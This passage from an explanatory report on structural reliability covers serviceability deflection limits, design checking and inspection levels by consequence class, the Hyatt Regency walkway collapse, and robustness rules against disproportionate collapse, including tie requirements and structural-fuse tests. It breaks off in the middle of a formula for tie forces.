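The office floor from the KFI example has a permanent load of 3 kN/m² and an imposed load of 2 kN/m². Suppose it rests on steel beams 8 metres long and 3 metres apart, each a standard European section 300 millimetres deep (IPE 300) in a common grade of steel (S275). The beams are strong enough, because the design load of 7.05 kN/m² produces a bending moment of 169 kilonewton-metres in each beam, and each can resist 173.

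The sag at the middle of a simply supported beam is

δ = 5wL⁴ / (384EI),

where w is the load per metre of beam, L the span, E the stiffness of steel (210,000 N/mm²) and I a measure of how well the beam's shape resists bending (8,356 cm⁴ here). Each kN/m² of floor load adds 9.1 millimetres.

CEN's draft suggests a deflection limit for each purpose. The checks for partitions and comfort leave out the initial sag under permanent load. Steel doesn't creep at room temperature, so for steel these checks include only the sag from imposed load.

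| Purpose | Combination | Load counted, kN/m² | Sag | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting brittle partitions | Characteristic | 2.0 | 18.2 mm | L/500 = 16.0 mm |
| Comfort | Frequent | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 9.1 mm | L/300 = 26.7 mm |
| Appearance | Quasi-permanent | 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.6 | 32.8 mm | L/250 = 32.0 mm |

The floor easily passes the reversible check for comfort but fails the irreversible one for partitions. If the designer had wrongly treated cracking as reversible and used the frequent load, the sag of 9.1 millimetres would have met even the 16-millimetre limit. The beams need to be 14 per cent stiffer, although they are already strong enough. The floor also narrowly fails on appearance, but this is easier to fix because the fabricator can curve the beams slightly upward to offset part of the sag.

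### How often and for how long

A single failure probability works well for cracking, because the first crack already requires a repair, but poorly for discomfort. Suppose a floor reaches its comfort limit exactly at the frequent load, which is exceeded 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. The failure probability at a random moment is then 1 per cent (β = 2.3). But the floor is almost certain to exceed the limit at least once in 50 years, so its lifetime β is far below the target of 0.

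In the shared model, if the structure's average capacity just equals the characteristic load, with no partial factors, the yearly β is 1.80, close to the JCSS target of 1.7 for irreversible states. If the capacity equals only half the characteristic load, as in the frequent combination for an office, β is −0.31 and the structure exceeds the limit in 62 per cent of years. That rate would be unacceptable for a lasting crack but may not matter for a sag that disappears by the next morning.

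The total time also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Those 88 hours could be a single half-week or 15 minutes every day, and the occupants would probably have different complaints in each case. ISO's 1998 edition allows for this by defining the frequent value either by the share of time the load is above it or by how often the load exceeds it. A client who cares about interruptions should specify both their number and their duration.

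### Limits that the client can change

Serviceability limits are much easier to change than the point at which a structure collapses. CEN's draft calls for requirements to be specified for each project, and its deflection limits are suggestions that the parties can replace if the authorities haven't set their own. For the office floor, the client could choose reinforced partitions, which have a suggested limit of L/350, or 22.9 millimetres, and the same beams would then pass. In the shared model, relaxing the limit from L/500 to L/350 raises β by about 1.1 without adding any steel. A serviceability β therefore means little unless the designer also states the limit.

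Letting clients agree to looser limits makes sense, since a client who accepts flexible partitions shouldn't have to pay for stiffer beams. But that client may sell the building before anyone notices the cracks, leaving the next owner to deal with them.

CEN's draft treats foundations more systematically, with five sensitivity classes based on how easily foundation movement harms the building or its equipment. For tilt, for example, lifts and escalators are in the most sensitive class. The suggested limit on differential settlement falls from 100 millimetres in the least sensitive class to 10 in the most sensitive. However, *Reliability Index for Serviceability Limit State of Building Foundations* describes conventional serviceability design as deterministic, with an unknown β, so the reliability behind such checks may be unknown.

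Reliably meeting a limit also doesn't show that the limit is right. *Towards optimum design for crack width limit states* finds current codes well calibrated to a β of 1.5 for cracks in concrete tanks and other water-retaining structures, but it calls for a review of both the permitted crack widths and the target. The main uncertainties are the formula that predicts crack width and the thickness of concrete covering the steel.

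### Costs that few people have estimated

Way, McLeod and Viljoen found that the literature defines the costs of serviceability failures and of preventing them at best qualitatively. This matters because serviceability requirements determine the dimensions of some structures, including water-retaining ones.

The office building shows how much depends on the missing figure. In Way and colleagues' 2022 summary of Rackwitz's generic method, a serviceability failure has its own cost and doesn't lead to rebuilding, and the average serviceability capacity is the ultimate capacity divided by 1.5. Applying this to the shared model, with one more unit of p still costing $15,000 a year and the cost of collapse left out, gives:

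| Cost of one serviceability failure | Share of C0 | Optimal yearly β | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1% | 1.55 | 6% |
| $1 million | 10% | 2.52 | 0.6% |
| $3 million | 30% | 2.89 | 0.2% |

Repainting a few walls might cost $100,000, while replacing the partitions and moving the tenants out could cost $1 million or more. A committee that hasn't decided which of these it means by a serviceability failure could defend most of the published one-year targets.

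Way, Bakker and colleagues estimated optimal serviceability targets for concrete structures. They took failure costs from research and engineering practice and adapted the generic optimisation to serviceability. The optimal one-year β for irreversible states was between 2.5 and 3.3. This range supports the 2.9 that codes took from existing practice and lies above all three JCSS values. However, some cases were far enough from 2.9 to justify an adjustment.

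One reason to expect higher targets is that adding stiffness can cost little. The stiffness of a solid, uncracked slab rises with the cube of its thickness, so a slab 10 per cent thicker is 33 per cent stiffer. The generic method assumes that capacity rises only in proportion to the dimension the designer changes.

The agreement with existing practice is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Way, Bakker and colleagues found no published derivation of the 2.9, which could partly be a by-product of designing for strength. If serviceability capacity is ultimate capacity divided by 1.5, a structure in the shared model with a β of 4.2 against collapse automatically has a β of 2.97 for serviceability. The steel office floor shows that a strong enough structure isn't always stiff enough, so designers still need to check stiffness separately.

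### Vibration in a hospital

Vibration is reversible because the floor becomes still soon after people stop walking or a machine stops running. But "reversible" refers only to the structure, not to what happens on it. The same trembling that may spill some coffee in an office could disturb a surgeon at a critical moment and permanently harm the patient.

JCSS's premise that serviceability failures cause no deaths is doubtful when a hospital floor's vibration interrupts an operation. Reclassifying the vibration as an ultimate limit state wouldn't fit CEN's draft well either, since that category concerns the safety of the structure and the floor is in no danger of breaking. It is therefore reasonable that JCSS sets no general target for reversible states, since a single value would have to cover both the spilled coffee and the interrupted operation.

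CEN's draft lists hospitals and laboratories among the buildings where designers need to consider vibration. The main check is that the floor's natural frequency, the rate at which it tends to vibrate, is above a minimum agreed for the project. If it isn't, the designer has to analyse the floor's movement in more detail. Under the draft, the load combinations should also suit the requirement being checked, so the designer can use a more demanding one than the usual frequent combination. For an operating theatre, the designer could check the strongest vibration expected during surgery, because a limit that the floor may exceed for 88 hours a year would be little use there.

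## Design checking and inspection by consequence class

The target reliabilities described so far, whether for collapse or for sagging floors, do not account for gross errors, so other measures have to prevent them. JCSS sets its targets on the condition that such measures, including supervision of design and construction, are in place, and its maximum failure probabilities apply only if the measures work. According to Formichi, the second-generation EN 1990 also calls for measures to avoid gross errors and limit their effects.

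Partial factors cover small errors, such as a beam that is a few millimetres too shallow. But Calgaro (2011), in *Safety philosophy of Eurocodes*, asks where small errors end and gross ones begin, and whether a mistake on site is comparable to the misuse of advanced software. Vondráčková, Voštová and Nývlt (2017), in *The human factor as a cause of failures in building structures*, define human error broadly, as any unintentional or inadequate decision at any level of an organisation. This includes errors by investors and managers as well as engineers.

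### Why rare mistakes cause most failures

Calgaro, who chaired the Eurocode committee, lists human error combined with poor supervision on site as the most frequent cause of structural failure. He also lists design mistakes, such as unsuitable models, underestimated loads and overlooked hazards. He estimates that a bridge under construction fails somewhere in the world about once a week. Finished structures are much safer. Melchers (1995), in *Human Errors and Structural Reliability*, calls the profession's safety record excellent and the risk of dying in a structural failure very low.

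In the shared model, mistakes can cause most failures even if few buildings contain one. Suppose a serious mistake leaves 1 in 100 ordinary (CC2) buildings with half the intended strength. Each of these buildings has a β of 2.09 and a 1.8 per cent chance of failing in a year, more than 1,300 times the intended 1.3 in 100,000. The average annual failure probability across all the buildings rises to 1.9 in 10,000, and 93 per cent of the failures occur in the 1 per cent of buildings with the mistake.

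Human error can therefore account for a high share of failures even if engineers seldom make serious mistakes. *Errors in Structural Engineering* cites Matousek's 1977 survey of 800 construction failures. A survey like this can show how many failures followed a mistake, but not how many mistakes lead to a failure, because it leaves out every mistake that a checker corrected or a generous safety margin absorbed.

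### Supervision levels in the 2002 edition

Annex B of EN 1990:2002 grades checking in the same three steps as strength, with design supervision levels (DSL) for the calculations and drawings and inspection levels (IL) for work on site.

| Reliability class | Design supervision | Who checks the design | Inspection level | Who inspects the construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC1 | DSL1 | The person who prepared it | IL1 | The people who did the work |
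| RC2 | DSL2 | Other people in the same organisation | IL2 | The organisation, under its own procedures |
| RC3 | DSL3 | A different organisation | IL3 | A third party |

The barn's designer can check the barn alone, while a colleague checks the office building and another firm checks the concert hall.

Checking one's own work catches careless errors better than it catches misunderstandings. STRUCTURE magazine (2008) describes studies in which engineers tended to "solve the wrong problem". They also applied familiar solutions to new problems without reviewing the basic parameters, and ruled out alternatives too quickly. An engineer who has misunderstood how a roof carries its load can repeat the arithmetic and get the same wrong answer.

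People's confidence in their own work is also a poor guide to its accuracy. Research on spreadsheets has found that people greatly overestimate the accuracy of the sheets they build, and that mistakes are rare in any one cell but very likely somewhere in a large sheet. If each of 1,000 steps in a calculation has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 63 per cent.

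### Four kinds of measure in the second generation

The new Annex B covers the designer's competence and the quality of the construction work as well as checking and inspection. CEN's 2020 draft gives these minimum levels:

| Consequence class | Design qualification and experience (DQL) | Design check (DCL) | Inspection (IL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | DQL1, enough for simple design | DCL1, self-checking | IL1, self-inspection |
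| CC2 | DQL2, enough for advanced design | DCL2, normal independent checking | IL2, normal independent inspection |
| CC3 | DQL3, enough for complex design | DCL3, extended independent checking | IL3, extended independent inspection |

The fourth measure is the execution class (EXC), which governs how carefully the builder must work. The draft refers to the separate execution standards for each material and notes that some materials may not have one. The table has no row for CC0 or CC4.

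Self-checking and self-inspection apply to every structure, so the higher levels add to them. The checker reviews the arithmetic, the assumed loads, the structural model, the knowledge of the ground, and whether the drawings agree with the calculations. Where appropriate, the checker makes a separate calculation instead of reviewing the designer's, to avoid inheriting a wrong model. Checkers and inspectors should concentrate on the parts whose failure would have the most serious consequences. In a concert hall, they would spend more time on the main roof trusses than on the door lintels.

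The new scheme defines independence less clearly than the old one. The old scheme's DSL3 requires checking by a different organisation, whereas the new draft lets each country define "normal" and "extended" independent checking. For DCL2, one country could accept a check by a colleague in the designer's own firm, while another could require a separate firm. Countries also decide which qualifications each DQL requires, so two countries could adopt the same table and get quite different checks.

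In 2011, Calgaro expected Annex B to become normative (binding). It is still informative in the published version, in BSI's 2026 edition. It has the same eight headings as the draft and leaves countries choices on qualifications, checking, execution and inspection. But the rest of the standard depends on such measures, because CEN's design rules assume adequate control and supervision during design and construction. A country that ignores Annex B therefore has to meet this assumption in some other way.

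CYS's *Cyprus National Annex* (2026), a draft from the Cypriot standards body, ties the minimum levels for qualifications, checking and inspection of foundations and other structures in the ground to their Geotechnical Category. This Eurocode grade reflects both the complexity of the ground and the consequences of failure. A modest building on difficult ground can therefore need a more experienced designer than its consequence class alone would suggest.

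### Independent checks in Germany and the engineer's seal in Missouri

Germany's states legally require independent checking of many larger or more difficult buildings. A *Prüfingenieur*, an experienced, state-recognised engineer who must be independent of the designer, checks the structural calculations and drawings, and often the construction. Simple buildings such as small houses are often exempt, so the German system also reserves its most expensive checks for the structures that warrant them.

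Missouri's system in the 1980s relied more on the designer's own certification. Under state law, engineers took responsibility for any drawing they marked with their professional seal, and the state could revoke their licences for gross negligence. This gave engineers a strong reason to be careful, but the penalty came only after something had gone wrong. Calgaro quotes a law based on the same principle, the Code of Hammurabi of about 1760 BC, which set death as the penalty for a builder if a badly built house collapsed and killed its owner.

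City officials provided some outside control. The Kansas City codes office approved the plans for a Hyatt Regency hotel, but a connection in those plans did not meet the city's building code.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

Three walkways hung from the roof of the hotel's lobby, which was about 15 metres high. The fourth-floor walkway was directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the roof down through both, and each walkway rested on nuts on the rods. The rods would have carried the weight of both walkways, but each connection between a rod and a beam would have carried weight from only one.

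*Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1988) describes how the engineers repeatedly missed the defect. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer at the structural engineering firm G.C.E. International, intended the steel fabricator, Havens, to design the connections. But his drawings left out loads shown on his preliminary sketches and indicated that he had already designed the connections, so Havens treated them as finished. Jack Gillum, G.C.E.'s president, sealed the drawings without reviewing them or making sure that someone else had.

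Havens then ran into fabrication problems and proposed two sets of rods instead of one. The upper set would hold the fourth-floor walkway, and the lower set would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one. The fourth-floor connections would then carry both walkways, which doubled their load. One of the architects asked Duncan whether the new arrangement was sound, and he said it was. The court inferred that Duncan had not made the calculations needed to know.

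Another chance came when Havens sent its detailed shop drawings for approval. A technician at G.C.E. checked the sizes and materials, noticed the change, and asked about it and the strength of the rods. Duncan replied that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept". G.C.E.'s procedures called for a detailed check of every connection of this kind, but nobody made one. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the drawings, according to the National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982).

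During construction, the lobby roof collapsed because of poor workmanship. While investigating, G.C.E. found mistakes in its own drawings for other parts of the lobby. The owner paid the firm an additional fee to check the design of the entire lobby, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel, but reported that it had also checked the walkways and found them satisfactory.

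On 17 July 1981, about a year after the Hyatt Regency hotel opened, between 1,500 and 2,000 people were in the lobby and about 63 were on the two walkways. A connection on the fourth-floor walkway failed when, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered*, the nut at the end of the rod slipped through the hole in the beam it was supposed to hold up. Both walkways fell, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186.

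The load at that moment was 31 per cent of what a connection designed to the city's code should have been able to carry. Even with the original rods, the connection would have had only about 60 per cent of the expected capacity, though it would have held that evening's crowd. The Bureau found that neither the materials nor the workmanship played a significant role. The state board revoked the licences of both engineers and the firm, and the court upheld its decision.

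Increasing the loads by 10 per cent, as KFI requires for CC3, would not have prevented this collapse, because nobody had done a calculation for this connection to which the factor could be applied.

The case also shows that a firm can skip its in-house checks. G.C.E.'s procedures called for the kind of check that DSL2 relies on, but the firm didn't carry it out. The hotel tower had 40 storeys, well above the 15-storey limit for hotels in CC2, so the Eurocode scheme would probably have put the building in CC3 and recommended a check by another firm. An outside engineer who calculated the strength of the connection would have found it far too weak with either arrangement of rods. But the three stamps show that several people can sign a design without each of them checking it, since each may be relying on the others.

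### How much a check is worth

The benefit of checking depends on the detection rate, the share of serious mistakes that a checker finds. Suppose again that 1 building in 100 has half its intended strength, and that engineers correct every mistake a checker finds. In the shared model, different measures then have these effects on an ordinary design:

| Measure | Calculated yearly Pf | Average yearly Pf including mistakes |
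|---|---|---|
| No check | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| No check, KFI of 1.1 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Check that finds half the mistakes | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Check that finds nine in ten | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Check that finds nine in ten, KFI of 1.1 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Checking doesn't change the calculated failure probability, so β doesn't reflect its benefit. A check that finds 58 per cent of the mistakes prevents as many failures as 10 per cent more strength, and one that finds 90 per cent prevents far more. This supports the preference in EN 1990:2002 for supervision over KFI in the highest class, provided the checkers are reasonably good. It is also consistent with the finding that gross errors barely affect the economically optimal strength, because checking removes mistakes that would be expensive to offset with extra strength.

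The model also gives a reason to grade checking by consequences. If a collapse costs $40 million in total, as for the office building, a check that finds nine in ten mistakes prevents about $6,500 of expected loss a year. With interest and replacement at 5 per cent a year, the check is worth up to $130,000 at the time of construction. If a collapse costs $400 million, the same check is worth $1.3 million. For a barn whose collapse would cost $400,000, it is worth only $1,300, which would pay for little of an outside engineer's time. These sums depend directly on the assumed rate of 1 mistake in 100 buildings.

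Records of collapses omit the mistakes that checkers caught, so they can't supply the detection rate. One way to measure it is to put known mistakes into a set of drawings and count how many the checkers find. Another is to give two checkers the same design. If one finds 20 mistakes, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, the second checker has found half of the mistakes the first one found. The second checker's 15 are therefore probably about half of the total, which suggests that there are 30 mistakes and that 5 remain undiscovered, since the two checkers found 25 between them.

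This estimate optimistically assumes that the checkers work independently and that all mistakes are equally easy to find. Two engineers with the same training may overlook the same unusual failure mode, in which case the estimate of remaining mistakes will be too low. The same problem limits the value of adding more checks. Two independent checks that each find 60 per cent of the mistakes would together find 84 per cent, but two checkers who trust the same wrong model may do no better than one.

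### Trading inspection for a smaller partial factor

EN 1990:2002 allows a smaller partial factor on strength if inspection is stricter than the class requires, to save material without reducing reliability. Calgaro warns against confusing such adjustments, which keep the probability of failure constant, with reliability differentiation, which deliberately changes it.

The argument is sound when inspection makes strength more uniform. The gap between inspected and uninspected brick walls in the American study of 1980 suggests the effect can be large. In the shared model, if inspectors reject enough poor material to reduce the coefficient of variation of strength from 0.15 to 0.10 with the same average, the structure reaches a β of 4.2 with a p of 3.54 instead of 3.86, a reduction of 8 per cent. If the engineer keeps using the old characteristic strength, the partial factor on strength can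 fall from 1.04 to 0.95.

But more uniform material also has a higher characteristic strength, which rises from 0.774 to 0.844 of the average. An engineer who uses this higher value together with the smaller factor counts the same improvement twice. β then drops to 3.92, and the failure probability is more than three times the intended value. In this example, updating the characteristic strength already accounts for the whole benefit of inspection, so the factor should stay at about 1.04.

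The trade also depends on later inspections, because the designer reduces the amount of steel or concrete before construction begins. If the builder falls behind schedule and the inspections don't take place, the structure is 8 per cent weaker but its strength is no less variable, and its failure probability is about three times the intended one.

Gross errors are the strongest objection. In the example, the reduction raises the annual chance of failure from 1.8 to 2.5 per cent for a building with half its intended strength. The inspection has to find at least 27 per cent of the mistakes that cause this to keep the total risk from rising. Careful inspectors may well do that for mistakes made on site, such as missing reinforcement.

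Site inspectors are much less likely to find a mistake in the design. The Hyatt Regency walkways would have fallen even if inspectors had confirmed that every rod and beam matched the approved shop drawings. A smaller partial factor is reasonable where tests show that inspection has made the material more uniform, but the calculations should still be checked separately.

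## Robustness and disproportionate collapse

Checkers don't catch every mistake and can't prevent gas leaks, so codes also try to limit how far damage spreads after part of a building fails. In Britain, these rules go back to Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of flats in London made of large precast concrete panels. In 1968, a gas explosion on the 18th floor knocked out a load-bearing panel at one corner. The structure above it fell, and the debris broke the floors below until the whole corner had collapsed, killing four people.

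*Progressive collapse* (Elkady, Augusthus Nelson and colleagues, 2024) rates the initial damage as minor. The panels were not adequately tied to each other, so the load that the missing panel had carried had no other path to the ground.

Engineers call a collapse disproportionate when the final damage far exceeds what the original event would explain. Robustness is the ability to suffer local damage without such a collapse. Calgaro distinguishes robustness from strength. If a building's stability depends on a single cantilever beam, the building isn't robust, however strong the beam is, because an unforeseen event could still destroy the beam.

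### The rules that followed

Arup's *Review of international research on structural robustness and disproportionate collapse* (2011), written for the British government, traces the rules from the first circular in November 1968. Under that circular, designers of panel blocks could either show that the building would stand with a critical section of load-bearing wall missing, or make the structure stiff and continuous enough to withstand a pressure of 5 pounds per square inch, about 34 kN/m².

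In 1970, new regulations extended both options to every building of five or more storeys. If any one column, beam or length of wall were hypothetically removed, the resulting failure could cover no more than 15 per cent of the storey or 750 square feet (70 m²), whichever was less, and had to stay within that storey and the ones directly above and below.

The Institution of Structural Engineers then proposed a simpler method for steel and concrete frames, with continuous ties running through every floor in two directions. Each tie had to carry a pull of 25 kN per metre of width for spans of up to 5 metres and floor loads of up to 7.2 kN/m², and proportionally more for larger spans or loads. The government accepted the proposal in 1971, and the tie rules in later English guidance come from it.

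### From no extra measures to a risk assessment

The 2004 edition of Approved Document A, England's official guidance on structural safety, replaced the five-storey threshold with four classes. Annex A of EN 1991-1-7, the Eurocode for accidental loads, uses the same four classes by splitting CC2 into 2a and 2b.

| Class | Typical buildings in the 2004 English guidance | Measures against disproportionate collapse |
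|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single-family houses of up to four storeys, farm buildings | None beyond ordinary design |
| 2a | Most other buildings of up to four storeys, single-storey schools | Horizontal ties, or floors anchored to the walls |
| 2b | Most buildings of five to 15 storeys, larger schools | Horizontal and vertical ties, or a check with each support removed in turn |
| 3 | Buildings of more than 15 storeys, grandstands for more than 5,000 people | Systematic risk assessment |

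Unlike KFI, which changes one number in a strength calculation, these classes change what the engineer has to do. For a barn, ordinary design is enough. For a small block of flats, the engineer follows a fixed rule about ties without analysing any accident. In class 2b, the engineer may have to work out how a damaged building would behave, and in class 3 must also decide which accidents to consider, including abnormal ones.

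The highest class leaves the most to judgement. Elkady and colleagues criticise EN 1991-1-7 for not stating which kinds of analysis a class 3 building needs, and Arup recommends guidance on what a systematic risk assessment should contain. The 2004 English text doesn't explicitly require ties in class 3 either. A 16-storey tower could therefore have fewer fixed requirements than a 15-storey one if its risk assessment were poor. CEN's 2020 draft of EN 1990 closes this gap by requiring CC3 buildings to meet a suitably adapted version of the CC2 requirements as well as undergo the wider assessment. But the draft's robustness measures apply only if the authority specifies them or the parties to the project agree on them. CEN considers ordinary Eurocode design robust enough for most structures.

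The wording of the class 2b requirements also changed during 2004. The first edition that year required horizontal ties in every class 2b building, together with either vertical ties or the removal check. An amended edition later that year made the removal check an alternative to both kinds of tie. Arup considers this inconsistent with the intended requirements, because a designer can now leave out the horizontal ties if the building passes the check.

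### Removing a column on paper

In the removal check, the engineer deletes one column or length of wall from the calculation, works out which floors would fall, and repeats this for every other support in every storey. *Approved Document A Structure* (2013) limits the damage to 15 per cent of the storey's floor area or 100 m², whichever is less. The 2013 amendments raised the area limit from 70 m² to 100 m², according to *Masonry design for Regulation A3*. CEN's draft gives the same figures, applied to each of two adjacent storeys, as an example of a tolerable limit.

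The 15 per cent limit governs storeys smaller than about 670 m². Larger storeys have a fixed limit of 100 m², which can be hard to meet in modern buildings. Arup reports that columns used to stand about 6 metres apart in both directions, whereas grids of 12 by 13.5 metres are now common. An interior column supports 36 m² of each floor in the older grid and 162 m² in the newer one, so losing one column in the newer grid would exceed the limit unless the floor can bridge the gap.

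If the floor can't bridge the gap left by a lost support, that support becomes a key element, and the engineer has to make it strong enough to survive the accident. The 2004 English guidance sets a design load of 34 kN/m² on the element and anything attached to it. The engineer applies this load horizontally and vertically, one direction at a time, together with a third of the normal wind and imposed load. On a wall panel 3 metres high and 4 metres long, 34 kN/m² totals about 410 kilonewtons, or the weight of 41 tonnes.

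EN 1991-1-7 recommends the same load, which goes back to the 1968 circular. Elkady and colleagues consider it unsuitable for most accidental situations. A lorry hitting a column, for example, concentrates its force near the ground instead of spreading it evenly over the surface. Arup objects that a key element creates a "cliff edge". The building is almost undamaged as long as the element holds, but a large area collapses once the load exceeds the element's strength. A building that can survive the loss of any one column has no such edge as long as only one is lost.

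### Three probabilities multiplied

The chance of a disproportionate collapse in a given year is the product of three probabilities:

P(collapse) = P(hazard) × P(local damage | hazard) × P(collapse | local damage).

The vertical bar means "given". For several hazards, the engineer calculates the product for each and adds the products, which is accurate enough when all the hazards are rare.

This example uses illustrative figures for a tower of 100 flats. Each flat has a 2 in 100,000 chance of a serious gas explosion in a year, so the tower has a chance of about 2 in 1,000. One in ten of these explosions destroys a load-bearing wall. Other causes, including vehicle impacts, fires and hidden construction mistakes, together have a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying a support in a year. Without ties, half of all these losses lead to a disproportionate collapse.

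| Measure | Yearly chance of losing a support | Chance that collapse follows | Yearly chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 50% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| No gas in the building | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Stronger walls that cut explosion damage tenfold | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 50% | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Ties that cut the spread of damage tenfold | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Removing the gas supply lowers the first probability, and strengthening the walls lowers the second, but both work only against explosions. The ties lower the last probability whatever destroyed the support. If the other causes were ten times as common as the engineer thought, removing the gas would prevent only a sixth of the collapses, but the ties would still prevent nine in ten.

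Real collapses have many causes. Of the 18 collapses that Elkady and colleagues list, only three began with an explosion. The others involved causes such as corrosion, overloading, fire, an earthquake, aircraft and the early removal of temporary supports. Calgaro therefore sees reducing the effect of unknown risks as the main value of robustness. EN 1990:2002 includes the consequences of human error among the events that must not cause disproportionate damage, so robustness offers some protection against the gross errors that the target reliabilities do not account for.

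The same feature makes it hard to set a target reliability. In CEN's draft, designs for identified accidents, such as a vehicle impact of known force, are expected to reach a target, but the robustness strategies generally have none. A target for total collapse probability would require a figure for every hazard, including unforeseen ones. Suppose a committee wanted the tower to meet a collapse probability of 1.4 in a million a year, the one-year equivalent of the Eurocode target for CC2. At a rate of 3 support losses per 10,000 tower-years, at most 0.5 per cent of losses could lead to collapse. If the true rate were 1 per 100,000, up to 14 per cent could.

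A committee could instead set a target for the last probability alone, and CEN mentions such a conditional reliability as a possibility. Existing rules mostly limit the damaged area. Arup compares this limit with a criterion from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. At normal office densities, 50 people occupy about 500 m², which Arup considers broadly similar to the collapse areas that the codes tolerate. But nobody drafting the guidelines tried to estimate how often such a collapse would happen.

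### Load paths, key members and segments

Annex E of CEN's draft lists three strategies, which designers can combine:

- Alternative load paths let the rest of the structure carry the load of a lost member. The designer provides them through ductile connections and spare capacity, or by following fixed rules for ties.
- Key members are strong enough to survive the accident. The designer uses either a notional accidental load, such as the 34 kN/m² above, or larger partial factors in the ordinary calculation.
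- Segmentation divides the structure at weaker members, so that one part can collapse without endangering the others.

Which strategy suits a building depends partly on which way a collapse would spread. CEN recommends alternative load paths against vertical collapse, where each falling floor overloads the next, as at Ronan Point. Segmentation suits buildings with a large footprint, where a collapse could spread sideways from bay to bay, but a joint between two halves of a tower doesn't protect the floors under the debris. CEN also warns that the fixed tie rules are for buildings of regular form and need special consideration where columns don't line up or one large beam carries several columns. The federal building in Oklahoma City depended on such a beam, and much of it collapsed in 1995 after a truck bomb destroyed the columns under the beam.

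Alternative load paths conflict with segmentation because ties also transmit the pull of a falling structure. If one column fails, the floor above it sags and hangs from the neighbouring columns, which have to resist being dragged inwards. If several columns fail, the hanging weight may be too much, and the ties can then pull down bays that would have stayed up on their own. CORDIS's *Fuse-based segmentation design*, a progress report on the European research project Endure, finds this risk greatest after large initial failures and in buildings with wide spans.

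A simple calculation shows when ties would do more harm than good. Suppose they lower the chance of a disproportionate collapse from 50 to 5 per cent after the loss of one support, but raise it from 60 to 90 per cent after the loss of several. Ties then reduce the number of collapses as long as fewer than 60 per cent of accidents destroy several supports. But if a collapse after the loss of several supports kills ten times as many people as one after the loss of a single support, ties save lives only if that share is below 13 per cent. Large initial failures are therefore important even if uncommon.

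### A building designed to break

The Endure team, at the Universitat Politècnica de València, has tried to combine continuity with segmentation. Its method places "structural fuses" along chosen lines. The fuses hold in normal use and after a small failure, so the building acts as one structure. They break after a large failure and disconnect the collapsing part from the rest.

The strength of a fuse has to satisfy two conditions:

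pull after a small failure < strength of the fuse < pull that would bring down the next columns.

Structural fuses are unusual because their strength has an upper limit as well as a lower one. A steel beam that is 15 per cent stronger than the engineer assumed has a useful reserve, but a fuse with the same extra strength may break too late. Fuse designers therefore need connections whose minimum and maximum strength they can predict.

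In June 2023 the team tested the idea on a purpose-built precast concrete building. It measured 15 by 12 metres and had two storeys, each 2.6 metres high, according to Archinect's *Lizard tails are effective at producing building collapse prevention strategies*. The researchers caused a large initial failure in one part of the building. That part collapsed, but the fuses isolated it and the rest stayed upright. Nirvan Makoond, Andri Setiawan, Manuel Buitrago and Jose Adam published the result in *Nature* in 2024. *Buildings that include weak points on purpose withstand more damage*, an announcement by the team's institute, ICITECH, describes the experiment as the first full-scale test of a method for stopping collapse after a large initial failure. The team expects the fuses to add little or no cost because they use conventional details and materials.

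The researchers have since tested two scaled-down sections of a cast-in-place concrete building and a full-scale steel building, from which they suddenly removed three columns. Nearly half of the steel building survived, according to ICITECH's *ENDURE project achieves major milestone with full-scale partial collapse test*. A follow-on project listed by CORDIS aims to bring the method into ordinary precast construction.

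These tests show that a fuse can separate a real building at the intended place, which calculations alone couldn't establish. They are weaker evidence of how much better the method is than ordinary ties, because that comparison depends on simulations and on the team's analysis of 40 past collapses. The precast building also had only two storeys, and debris from 15 storeys would hit the lower floors much harder. For vertical collapse, CEN recommends load paths instead of segments.

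### American rules

ASCE 7 deals with spreading failures partly by setting stricter reliability targets for them. Separate American documents require the engineer to analyse a damaged building, and much of the work on them concerned government buildings that might be attacked.

The General Services Administration, which manages federal offices, bases its 2016 guidelines on the removal of load-bearing members. A building's category depends on its value, its importance and how attractive it is as a target. Engineers may use a simple static calculation for regular buildings of up to ten storeys, while taller irregular ones may need a simulation of how the structure moves after suddenly losing a column. The 2016 version drops the fixed tie forces that earlier versions included.

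The Department of Defense keeps ties in its own criteria, UFC 4-023-03. For a building in Risk Category II, the designer can use either ties with local strengthening or a full analysis of alternative load paths. The two agencies have thus reached opposite conclusions about whether ties are an acceptable substitute for analysis, although they work in the same country and consider similar threats.

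ASCE published a general standard on disproportionate collapse, ASCE 76-23, which draws on both documents and on EN 1991-1-7. It covers new and existing buildings and relies mainly on alternative load paths. The engineer assigns each building to one of four Collapse-Resistant Design Categories, A to D, by considering the consequences of a collapse, the building's ASCE 7 Risk Category, the likelihood of a hazard and the structure's vulnerability to it. A low-risk site can therefore influence the category, while the European classes depend only on building size and use.

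Elkady and colleagues point out a weakness in the government guidelines, which tell engineers to remove one support at a time and assume that the rest of the building is intact. A bomb that destroys one column has probably damaged others nearby.

### How good is the evidence for ties?

The strongest argument against fixed tie rules is that the prescribed forces may be too small to hold up a floor. Suppose an interior support disappears and the floor on each side, with a span L, hangs from its ties like a cable. If w is the floor load and T the tie force per metre of width, the floor must sag by about

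s = wL² / (2T)

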